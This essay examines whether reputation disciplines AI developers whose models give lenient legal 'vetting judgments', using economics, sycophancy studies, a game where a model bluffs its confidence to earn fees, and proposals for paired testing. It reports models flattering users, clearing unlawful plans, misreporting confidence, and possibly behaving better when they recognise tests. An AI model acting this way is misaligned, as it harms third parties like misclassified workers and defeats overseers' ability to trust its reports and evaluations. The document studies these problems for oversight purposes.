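# Whether developer reputation can discipline AI systems that advise millions of people

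## How reputation is meant to keep an adviser strict

A gatekeeper is an intermediary whose approval others rely on and who can block misconduct by withholding it. Examples include auditors, who can refuse to sign a company's accounts, law firms, which can decline to call a deal lawful, and rating agencies, which can deny a shaky bond a good grade. The party that wants the approval usually pays for it, so gatekeepers may be too willing to give it. The standard reply is that an adviser relies on its reputation to attract all its clients, so being caught favouring one should cost it far more than any single client can pay.

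AI models now give advice of the same kind. People and firms ask them whether their plans are lawful, sound or permitted, and a single model may answer millions of them. The company that trains the model and offers it under its name (the developer) also has a reputation to lose. But the old argument may not carry over unchanged, because economists worked out its several parts for sellers who differ from an AI developer in important ways.

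### Where the argument comes from

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce the promise and the buyer cannot check the quality before paying. They made honesty easier to sustain by assuming that customers talk to one another freely, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them by the next period.

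Even that is not enough if competition has driven the price of good work down to its cost. An honest firm then earns no extra profit that it could lose by cheating, while a cheat can charge the same price for shoddy work, at least once. Every firm therefore has reason to cheat and does. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can verify for themselves. To sustain good work, the price must be above its cost. The premium gives an honest firm a continuing extra profit, which economists call a rent, and the firm loses it if it loses its reputation.

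Let R be the extra profit from one period of honest work, C the profit from one period of cheating, and r the interest rate per period. The honest stream is worth R/r today. Cheating pays once, at the end of the period, and is worth C/(1 + r) today. Honesty is therefore more profitable if C/R is less than (1 + r)/r. At an interest rate of 5%, this limit is 21, so a firm keeps its promises unless one period of cheating brings in more than 21 times as much as a period of honest work. This wide margin explains some of the confidence people place in reputation.

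Klein and Leffler traced this idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because customers entrust them with precious metal. McLennan and Park applied it to auditors. In their model, two kinds of auditor have identical skills, but one kind starts with a reputation for honesty. Under certain conditions, the reputable auditors refuse bribes for fear of losing that reputation, and they charge higher fees. The disreputable ones take bribes because even persistent refusal would not earn them a good reputation. Reputation therefore disciplines those who already have a good one and make money from it.

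The word "gatekeeper" came into this debate from law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish private parties who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it, but could have stopped it by withholding their cooperation. He called this "gatekeeper liability". Reputation may substitute for that liability. If accountants are already strict because they want to protect their reputation, the threat of a lawsuit adds little.

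American courts have reasoned this way when applying *in pari delicto*, a doctrine that stops one wrongdoer from suing another over a wrong they share. Under this doctrine, a company whose managers broke the law often cannot sue the outside advisers who failed to catch them. Shapira and Eckstein (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, describe how judges justify this partly on the grounds that advisers have too much reputation at stake to give in to a single client.

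### The gain from leniency against the expected loss

For a single decision the argument comes down to three quantities. Call g the adviser's gain from a lenient answer, that is, from clearing something that a careful and impartial expert would not clear. Call L the future business the adviser loses if the favour comes out. And call p the detection probability, the chance that the lenient answer becomes known to people whose opinion affects that future business. An adviser who cares only about money stays strict while

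g < p × L.

Suppose a client's fees for a favourable answer are worth $50,000 to an adviser, and the adviser's good name is worth $20 million in future business. The name is worth 400 times the fees, which is what people have in mind when they say that no one client is worth the risk. Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on the probability of detection. If it is 1%, the expected loss from leniency is $200,000, four times the gain, so the adviser does better by being strict. If it is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $20,000, and leniency comes out $30,000 ahead. The break-even probability is 0.25%, or one in 400.

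In effect, Klein and Leffler set p at 1, since they assume every customer hears of every fraud. They acknowledge in a footnote that if customers communicate imperfectly or forget, firms gain more from cheating in the short run, and the premium that keeps them honest has to rise. With human gatekeepers, p is surely well below 1, because damning facts have to surface, spread, convince outsiders and seem to predict how the adviser will behave.

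L also has to be a net figure, because exposure may drive some clients away and attract others. Klein and Leffler illustrate hard-to-measure quality with the taste of a hamburger, and a customer who gets a bad one has reason to complain and eat elsewhere. But a client who gets a lenient opinion has received what it wanted, and the people the opinion harms were never customers. Shapira and Eckstein describe the result as a two-sided reputation market, in which advisers want to look diligent to prosecutors and investors and accommodating to the managers who hire them. L could therefore be small for an adviser whose clients mostly want a yes.

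Shapira and Eckstein say nobody has systematically examined how well reputation disciplines compliance advisers in practice, and they know of no evidence that these advisers lose later business because of past failures. They do offer counterexamples, such as JPMorgan, which paid $1.7 billion in 2014 for failing to report suspicious transactions connected with Bernard Madoff's fraud but kept PwC, its auditor since 1965. This is suggestive but not decisive, because an auditor can keep an old client and still lose several prospective ones, and nobody observes those losses.

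Coffee's *Understanding Enron*, a comment on the collapse of the energy company Enron, argues that during the 1990s auditors and lawyers came to expect lower liability costs and greater benefits from going along with managers' misbehaviour, and that companies then managed and restated their earnings more often. Liability is a separate cost from lost business, so it adds to the right-hand side of the condition. The fall in expected liability apparently made a large difference, which it should not have done if reputation had been enough to keep auditors and lawyers strict.

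### A delivery company asks an AI model

Suppose a parcel delivery company sets its drivers' routes and hours and expects them to work for nobody else. It wants to treat them as independent contractors, who run their own businesses, rather than as employees, because contractors are cheaper. A company generally does not owe contractors a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay, and does not pay or withhold employment taxes for them. A manager describes the arrangement to an AI model and asks whether it is allowed.

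The rules differ from country to country, but assume that a careful expert who heard these facts would say "probably not", because the company controls the work so closely. The model's answer is that contractor status should be fine as long as the drivers sign an agreement to that effect. Any answer to the manager's question is a vetting judgment, an adviser's view on whether a planned act is lawful, sound or permitted. This one is lenient. It pleases the company, which is the model's principal (the party it serves), at least until an inspection. The drivers lose pay and protection and the tax authority loses revenue, though neither took part in the conversation.

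The developer gains very little from this one answer, perhaps part of a monthly subscription. If g is $50 and L is still $20 million, leniency pays only when the chance of exposure is below one in 400,000. But a developer does not decide question by question whether to be lenient. Training gives a model general tendencies, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the developer gains from every user who likes the result. The total gain from a lenient model should therefore be compared with the expected loss if people find out that it is lenient. Both may be very large, and it is not obvious how large L is for a developer with many products under one name.

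No one has published a count of how many vetting judgments AI models give, but figures for related uses are large. About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), and roughly 6% came from people looking for a view on what to do next. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) estimates that at least 4 million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, launch or run a business, and it lists legal and compliance help among the capabilities that AI now makes available to small firms. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high number, though it calls this one conservative.

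The best evidence on legal questions comes from Britain. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people that the law-reform organisation ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Among 18-to-24-year-olds the share was 26%. Common subjects included employment, faulty goods and tenancies, though the questions came from people in disputes and not from employers planning ahead.

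Only 6% of these chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, so those who got a bad answer often had some chance of finding a better one elsewhere. But they were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), and solicitors are probably best placed to notice when an answer is too favourable to the user.

Lenient answers can also lead to lawsuits. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, reports two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of filings by Americans who represent themselves. In the lawsuit named in the title, the insurer alleges that a woman settled a disability claim and her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. She showed ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used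 the chatbot to produce two lawsuits and more than 60 filings. If the allegations in this pending case are true, an agreeable answer harmed an outsider, as it does the drivers, but this outsider was an insurance company with the means to sue.

Four things change when the adviser is a model instead of a law firm. A single lenient answer is hard to detect, because the model gives it in a private conversation with the party that wanted it. The developer has one reputation for all the model's answers, whether they are about employment law or cake recipes. A model that misjudges one delivery company will tend to misjudge the next thousand in the same way, and rival models may well do so too. Finally, no individual risks a career, a licence or savings on the answer.

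### Agents that are supposed to refuse

This matters more once the model acts as well as advises. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. These agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer as a human expert would. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper mainly concerns high-stakes settings, especially government, and core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but the same logic applies to a delivery company's payroll. A law-following agent told to move two hundred drivers onto contractor terms should decline if the move is illegal.

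Before the agent can decline, it has to judge that the move is illegal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, themselves note that an agent that passed every legal question to a human lawyer would lose much of its efficiency, so it needs reasonably reliable legal reasoning of its own. The safeguard therefore depends on the legal judgment of a model whose principal would like it to approve the move. A lenient agent could sincerely follow the law as it understands it and still put the drivers on the wrong contracts.

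An adviser should be as strict as a careful expert, who sometimes says yes, not as strict as possible. According to the same workshop report, people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of. An agent that refused every doubtful request would also be of little use.

A human employee who gets such an order has personal reasons to hesitate. The workshop report lists fear of prison, damage to reputation, the unpleasantness of litigation and personal morality, and notes that an agent built only to do what its principal intends would by default lack many of them. Any outside pressure has to reach the agent through the companies that build and deploy it. Participants disagreed about how much of that pressure legal liability could supply. The sceptics pointed to insurance, since the threat of a lawsuit influences an insured company only to the extent that its insurer can price or reduce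 the risk, and insurers do not seem to have managed this in cybersecurity. Others noted that existing law and the market will constrain these companies even without new regulation. The market constrains them mostly through reputation, and the strength of that constraint depends on p and L.

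## Why a single lenient judgment is rarely noticed

The detection probability p in the formula covers a chain of events, all of which must happen for a lenient judgment to hurt the developer's reputation. In the earlier parcel company example, an AI model has just told the manager that contractor status should be fine.

The company has to act on the answer, and the drivers have to be worse off as a result. Then someone, perhaps a tax inspector or a driver's lawyer, has to look into the arrangement and discover that the manager relied on an AI model. Whoever learns of the answer has to see it as a favour to the user rather than as a mistake any adviser might occasionally make. And the story has to reach people whose opinion affects what the developer can sell.

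Most lenient answers will go unnoticed or never be traced to the chatbot. Drivers wrongly classed as contractors may not know what they are missing if they have never worked as employees. An inspector wants to know how the company treats its drivers and has little reason to ask who told the manager that this was allowed. The manager could blame the chatbot, but the transcript would also show how the manager put the question. Because contractor status is a matter of degree, a wrong answer can also easily look like an honest judgment.

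Nobody has measured the odds at each step, so these figures are invented. Suppose that 10% of lenient judgments cause harm that someone investigates, that 10% of those investigations trace the decision to the model's answer, and that 1% of the traced cases end with outsiders publicly calling the answer lenient. Multiplying the three gives one in 10,000. The law firm in the earlier example did better by being lenient once p fell below one in 400. At one in 10,000, its expected loss would be $2,000, against a gain of $50,000.

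### What a few public cases reveal

People who trust in reputation are right that a lenient model will probably be the subject of a scandal sooner or later, because a model gives far more answers than a law firm does. Suppose it makes a million vetting judgments and 3% of them are lenient. If one in 10,000 of those 30,000 lenient judgments becomes public, that makes about 3 public cases. The chance that there are none is roughly e⁻³, or 5%, so the developer has about a 95% chance of at least one embarrassment.

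Even a good model will probably have some lenient judgments become public. Any adviser sometimes clears a plan that it should have stopped. If we suppose that a leniency rate of 2% is as low as anyone could reasonably ask, a model with that rate would still produce about 2 public cases per million judgments.

| Leniency rate | Lenient answers per million | Public cases expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of exactly three |
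|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 6% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2 | 86% | 18% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 22% |
| 4% | 40,000 | 4 | 98% | 20% |

Suppose three cases come to light. Someone who initially thought rates of 2% and 3% were equally likely should now put about 55% on the higher rate, only slightly more than the initial 50%. Even a model with twice the acceptable rate would produce exactly three cases about as often as a model with the acceptable rate.

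With 100 million judgments, the two models would produce about 300 and 200 public cases, a gap too wide for chance to explain. But outsiders still couldn't infer the leniency rate from the count, because the count also depends on how many judgments the model gave and how often lenient ones become public, and they know neither. If the odds of exposure were 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the acceptable model would also produce 300 cases. A few reporters taking an interest in chatbot errors might be enough to raise the odds that much.

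Suppose, as before, that a lenient answer earns the developer $50 and a scandal costs it $20 million. Suppose also that the public reacts only once, and in the same way to one case as to thirty. Over a million judgments, being lenient 3% of the time instead of 2% earns the developer an extra $500,000. It also raises the chance of a scandal from 86% to 95%, which adds about $1.7 million to the expected loss, so the developer does better by being strict. Over 10 million judgments, the extra gain is $5 million, but a scandal is almost certain at either rate, so the extra leniency adds only about four cents to the expected loss.

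If each public case instead costs the developer $20 million, ten extra cases cost $200 million, which gives it a strong reason to be strict. The deterrent therefore depends on customers responding to the number of cases, but they cannot easily tell whether a high number comes from a lenient model or a heavily used one.

### The user got the answer it wanted

The user is in the best position to notice a lenient judgment, because they know the question, have read the answer and see the result. But a user who hoped for a yes and got one has no reason to complain, and experiments suggest that such users often think the advice was particularly good.

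*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how readily 11 leading models endorse what users have done or propose to do. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also compiled 6,560 statements about harmful acts, some of them deceptive or illegal. In one, the user considers pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed 47% of these acts on average. Responding to such statements is fairly close to making a vetting judgment, although many of them concern private life rather than business.

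Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how users react. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the endorsing model were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the situation.

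Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". A user who suspected flattery might mention it to someone, but these users mistook agreement for impartiality, so they saw nothing to report.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for flattery. An experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral option. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood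 them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Newer work suggests that the market may not push developers towards ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing up a portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because it also gave them useful information and they allowed for its bias. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had predicted the opposite.

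Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also gave the tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured whatever the user was leaning towards, but the tendency has not grown since 2024. The researchers suggest that developers may already have found roughly the amount of validation that users like best.

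In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions: told to put accuracy first, told to flatter mildly, told to flatter heavily, and given no special instructions. All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the heavy flatterer 8.7%.

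Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the version without special instructions, and it also scored lower on satisfaction and respect. The flattering versions scored no better than the one without special instructions. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected to its tone.

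If these findings carry over to vetting judgments, a developer has little to gain by making a typical model more lenient and something to lose by making it stricter. That is less alarming than a race to the bottom, but it doesn't make a lenient judgment more likely to be detected. Users do object to gross flattery, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 after they did, but a legal answer can be lenient without praising the user.

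People may also be less likely to allow for a chatbot's bias where doing so matters most. Someone who divides a portfolio badly bears the loss, so they have good reason to be skeptical of an agreeable chatbot. The parcel company has less reason to be skeptical, because it saves money when the chatbot says yes and the drivers bear the consequences.

### When the victims are not customers

The drivers can't easily complain about the model, because they see their pay and their contract but never saw the conversation. Outsiders can occasionally tell that a model was involved. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, the insurer in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* could quote the user's own description of ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers. A driver would need some luck to find anything similar.

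Even if everyone learns what happened, the developer's loss may be small if the victims were not its customers. The best evidence comes from finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) relies on an unusual British practice. Between 2001 and early 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange generally announced nothing about a case until they had finished investigating and set the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and its direct cost at the same time.

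The study uses 40 of these announcements, chosen because no earlier leak or other company news distorted the share price reaction. For each, it compares the company's share price over three days with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market, then subtracts any fine and compensation from the loss. It treats the remaining loss as the reputational penalty, meaning the future business that a firm loses because others trust it less. Over all 40 cases, this penalty was nearly nine times the fines, so a damaged reputation can certainly hurt a firm.

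Nearly all of that loss came from 26 cases in which the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies. The reputational penalty in those cases averaged 2.31% of the company's market value. The study found no penalty in the other 14 cases, where the victims did not trade with the firm. Shares in those firms did slightly better than the market, but the difference was well within chance. Lighter fines do not explain the gap between the two groups, since fines took a larger share of company value in the 14 cases than in the 26.

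Four of the 14 cases closely resemble the lenient judgment. In these, banks had broken what Armour and colleagues call "gatekeeper" obligations, rules meant to stop clients from laundering money. Lax checks are convenient for the client but harm strangers. Investors seem to have concluded, reasonably, that such a failure would not drive customers away.

With only fourteen cases, a modest penalty could go undetected. But the pattern persisted when the researchers restored excluded cases, raising the total to 80, and it agrees with most earlier research, which is largely American. In a column for VoxEU, they conclude that regulators should punish wrongs against third parties much more heavily than wrongs against customers and investors.

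Some lenient answers hurt the user. If the tax authority bills the parcel company for several years of unpaid employment taxes, the company has a reason to warn others about the advice. Reputation should therefore give a developer a stronger motive to avoid bad advice that hurts its users than bad advice that hurts only other people.

### How a bluff passes for bad luck

An investigator who has traced a bad answer to the model still has to decide whether the model favoured the user or got the law wrong. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a simplified version of this problem mathematically and then test it on a language model.

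In each of the two rounds of their game, a user has a task that she can do herself or delegate to an AI agent for a fee. In the version they gave to the language model, a finished task is worth 1 to the user, doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50, and the fee is 0.10. She always succeeds when she does the task herself, which leaves her with 0.50. If the agent has a probability q of success, delegating leaves her with q − 0.10 on average, so she should delegate only if q is above 0.60. The agent succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard ones 15% of the time. It observes the task's difficulty and reports either high or low confidence.

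The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees over the two rounds. The user pays the fee even if the agent fails, and she sees how well it does only if she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. A strategic agent facing a hard task reports high confidence, so she delegates the task, and it fails. Because she believes that agents report high confidence only on easy tasks, she assumes this was one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong and learns nothing about the agent's honesty. The agent earns a fee without harming its reputation. Every strategic agent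 would therefore bluff, and the user's belief that they are all honest would be wrong.

Bluffing becomes risky only if the user already suspects it. Suppose a user delegates only after a high report and would stop trusting the agent after one failure. Bluffing on a hard task earns the agent one fee now but has an 85% chance of losing it the next. If the agent gives the present round a weight of δ and the next round 1 − δ, it bluffs on every hard task when δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), or when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. If the user trusts the agent enough that one failure would not change her mind, it always bluffs, however patient it is.

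This last result complicates the usual argument for reputation. In McLennan and Park's model, auditors refuse bribes to keep their good reputations. In the Confidence Game, a good reputation also shields the agent from blame, because a user who already trusts it will tend to put a failed task down to chance.

An experiment tested how a real model would behave by giving the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model was told its true chance of success each time, so a false report could not come from misjudging the task. Over about 4,000 trials with varying levels of trust and patience, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances on easy ones. Where the theory calls for bluffing every time, it bluffed on about 72% of hard tasks, apparently because it underestimated how likely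 the user was to delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure. The prospect of losing trust therefore restrained it somewhat, but partly because of these errors.

In a second experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. When asked plainly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, it reported 86% and got 67% right, so its overconfidence roughly doubled, from 9 to 19 percentage points.

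Warning the user about the bluffing would only partly help. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, at the measured level of bluffing, a trusting user loses 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs, she could recover less than a third of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the agent's reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough.

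These results come from a two-round game and a single model that was told it was strategic and should maximise its payoff. The 56% rate also depends on the prompt's wording, and other versions produced rates of up to 86%. The results show that a model can bluff when it has a reason to, but they don't tell us how often deployed chatbots mislead their users, because those chatbots aren't given such instructions.

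The agent also earns a fee for delegation, whereas an adviser vetting a plan gains when the user is satisfied with the answer. That difference probably makes leniency harder to catch than bluffing. The user in the game wants the truth and sees every failure she pays for, while the parcel company's manager wants a yes and may never find out that it was wrong. Even an outsider who did find out would have only one wrong answer as evidence, and honest advisers give wrong answers too. An honest adviser's errors should include plans wrongly stopped as well as plans wrongly cleared, but checking for this requires comparing many answers.

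## What repeated testing of a model can reveal

An AI model will answer the same question a thousand times, whereas a law firm would send the client a large bill and soon ask them to stop. Outsiders can therefore ask a model for many judgments and count the lenient ones, rather than wait for a lenient judgment to do harm, leave a trace and reach the newspapers. This is the best reply to the argument that leniency is too rarely noticed to matter. Because testers know how many questions they asked, they can estimate the rate of leniency, which they couldn't do from a count of public scandals.

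### The same facts from both sides

To test a model with the parcel company's plan, the tester writes down the facts about how the company controls its drivers, then includes them in three questions. In the first, the manager wants to treat the drivers as contractors and asks whether that is allowed. In the second, a law student with nothing at stake asks about the same company. In the third, a driver asks whether the company may do this to him. The tester asks each question in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence the next.

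The tester removes anything in the answers that shows who asked, shuffles them and gives them to employment lawyers, who mark whether each answer approves the plan. She repeats this with many other plans, some of which should be lawful, because otherwise a model that rejected every plan would get a perfect score.

Suppose the model clears unlawful plans 12% of the time for managers, 5% for students and 1% for drivers. The students' 5% roughly measures ordinary error, and the gap of seven percentage points between managers and students measures the model's favour towards managers. The gap between managers and drivers is eleven points, but four of those come from the model pleasing the drivers.

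Unlike a single wrong answer, the paired test can separate favour from honest error, because honest errors should be equally common whoever asks. But if the model has learned too permissive a reading of employment law and gives it to everyone, the test shows no gap, even though the drivers still lose their sick pay. The tester therefore also needs the lawyers' verdicts on the answers.

### How many questions it takes

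Say that 2% is the highest acceptable leniency rate, and the tester wants to know whether a model is at 3%. She accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when the true rate is 2%, and she wants an 80% chance of finding one when it is 3%. The number of questions she needs is

n = (1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.03 − 0.02)².

The 1.96 and the 0.84 come from the two error rates she has chosen, and the square roots measure how much single answers vary at each leniency rate. The result is about 1,750 graded questions. A larger difference takes far fewer questions to detect, only about 230 if the model's leniency rate is 5%.

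Comparing two models with each other, rather than one model with a fixed limit, takes about 3,800 questions per model because both rates are uncertain. Testing each plan once for the manager and once for the student reduces the number, because each plan acts as its own control. If the model clears 1.5% of the plans only for the manager and 0.5% only for the student, about 1,570 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

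The tester has to ask about different plans, because asking about one plan 1,750 times shows precisely how the model treats that plan but little about how it treats others. If she asks 175 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, her 1,750 answers contain only as much information as single answers to about 320 different questions.

Almost all the cost of the test is the lawyers' time. If grading cost $40 per answer, an invented figure, 1,750 answers would cost $70,000. That is small compared with what may be at stake. In the earlier example, a leniency rate of 3% instead of 2% earned the developer an extra $5 million over 10 million judgments and hardly changed its risk of a scandal. If a published test result exposing the leniency would cost the developer $20 million, the extra leniency pays only while the chance of such a result is below 25%.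 Because the test catches the model 80% of the time, the chance that somebody runs one and publishes the result must be above about 31% to deter the developer.

### What the tests have found

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered evaluation of AI legal research tools, meaning that the researchers committed to a method before seeing any results. Some vendors had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements). The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4. Outsiders can therefore check a closed product against its maker's advertising. But the audit didn't measure leniency, because an invented precedent can damage the user's case as easily as help it. The products it tested are also now more than two years old.

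*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring leniency. It uses 461 published court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under American law. For each case, legal experts wrote two versions of the facts, one as the client would tell them in everyday language and one as the court found them. A language model plays the client, and the model under test can ask it questions for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. A panel of models from other companies then grades the conversation and the memo against both versions. Legal experts checked 422 of the panel's decisions and agreed with 95.5% of them.

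The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Many models were much better at collecting the client's facts than at correcting them. GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the relevant facts but handled only 50% of them properly in light of the court record. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether a contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus, and it scored zero on the legal issues.

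Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, and the label seems fair for the pay dispute. But no neutral party put the same facts to the models for comparison, so some of the low scores may reflect weak legal reasoning instead.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did tell each story from both sides, although their stories are personal quarrels. They used 1,000 disputes from the same Reddit forum as Cheng and colleagues, and in each one the forum had cleared the person posting. Each dispute also has a second version, told by the other person, whom the forum held at fault. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had to answer each version with only "at fault" or "not at fault". A model that clears both tellers is probably favoring whoever tells the story.

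DeepSeek cleared both tellers in 82.3% of the pairs when the researchers used its API, the connection for programmers, and in 43% with its public chatbot. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the test had no option for finding neither person at fault and counted that verdict as sycophantic too.

Models may be more impartial when the user has no stake in the answer. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT criminal appeals that varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favored upholding the conviction. Human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant, but GPT's decisions hardly depended on sympathy. This suggests that a neutral question is a reasonable baseline for a paired test.

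Misleading legal authority can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), accuracy on one set of legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the researchers added more misleading material. Accuracy on medical questions fell less, from 65.2% to 50.5%. Larger models deferred more to the false authority than smaller ones. A manager who cites an impressive but irrelevant ruling might therefore get a yes that the model would not have given on the facts alone, and a test that uses only the facts would miss this.

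### Why a good result can mislead

The lawyers who grade the answers will sometimes disagree or make mistakes, and at such low rates even rare mistakes matter. If they wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as lenient, a model with a true rate of 2% will appear to be at almost 3%. Pairing also helps here, because graders who don't know who asked should make the same mistakes on both versions, and most of those mistakes cancel out when the two versions are compared. The tester could also use only plans on which all the experts agree, but that would remove the doubtful cases, where a model has the most room to favour the user.

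Researchers also disagree about what to count as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, found that when the Reddit forum had blamed someone, models cleared that person in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. It also scores replies for softer behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts ordinary warmth as sycophancy. In one comparison in *FIGS*, ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged both replies, and only its framing scorer, which checks whether a reply accepts the user's account of the situation, distinguished them. Tests of vetting judgments can avoid most of this dispute by grading only whether the model cleared the plan, not how kindly it worded the reply.

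Testers may also measure a different product from the one people use. Klem and Peters found that the public chatbots were generally more sycophantic than the same companies' models reached through an API. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in the chatbot. If half of the API answers were sycophantic, 88% of the chatbot's would be. Yet 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a review they cite relied mainly on APIs. Published figures may therefore understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter, but testers can't simply adjust them upwards, because DeepSeek's verdicts on the paired disputes differed in the opposite direction.

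Real questions are also less complete than test questions. The manager may forget, or choose not, to mention that the drivers can't work for anyone else. In *DLawBench*, the models did worse with simulated clients who were deferential or reluctant to elaborate than with cooperative ones, so a test that supplies all the facts at once will probably overstate how well a model advises real users.

If a model recognises a test, it may answer more strictly than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that its models notice tests more often than the company believes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better in safety tests because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If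 two organisations with good access can't settle this, an outsider with a list of neat legal questions can't rule out that a model recognised the test. Pairing questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model that becomes strict on both versions will also show a smaller gap. Imitating the style of real questions and spreading the test questions over many accounts would help.

Another problem is that developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system could learn to do well with their simulated clients without becoming a competent legal interviewer. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but then everyone else has to trust the tester.

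Results also go out of date quickly. The study by Klem and Peters appeared in November 2026 and covers ChatGPT-5.3, although *DLawBench* had already included GPT-5.5 in June. A developer can also change a chatbot's hidden instructions between versions. Repeating the questions takes little work, but the lawyers have to grade every new set of answers.

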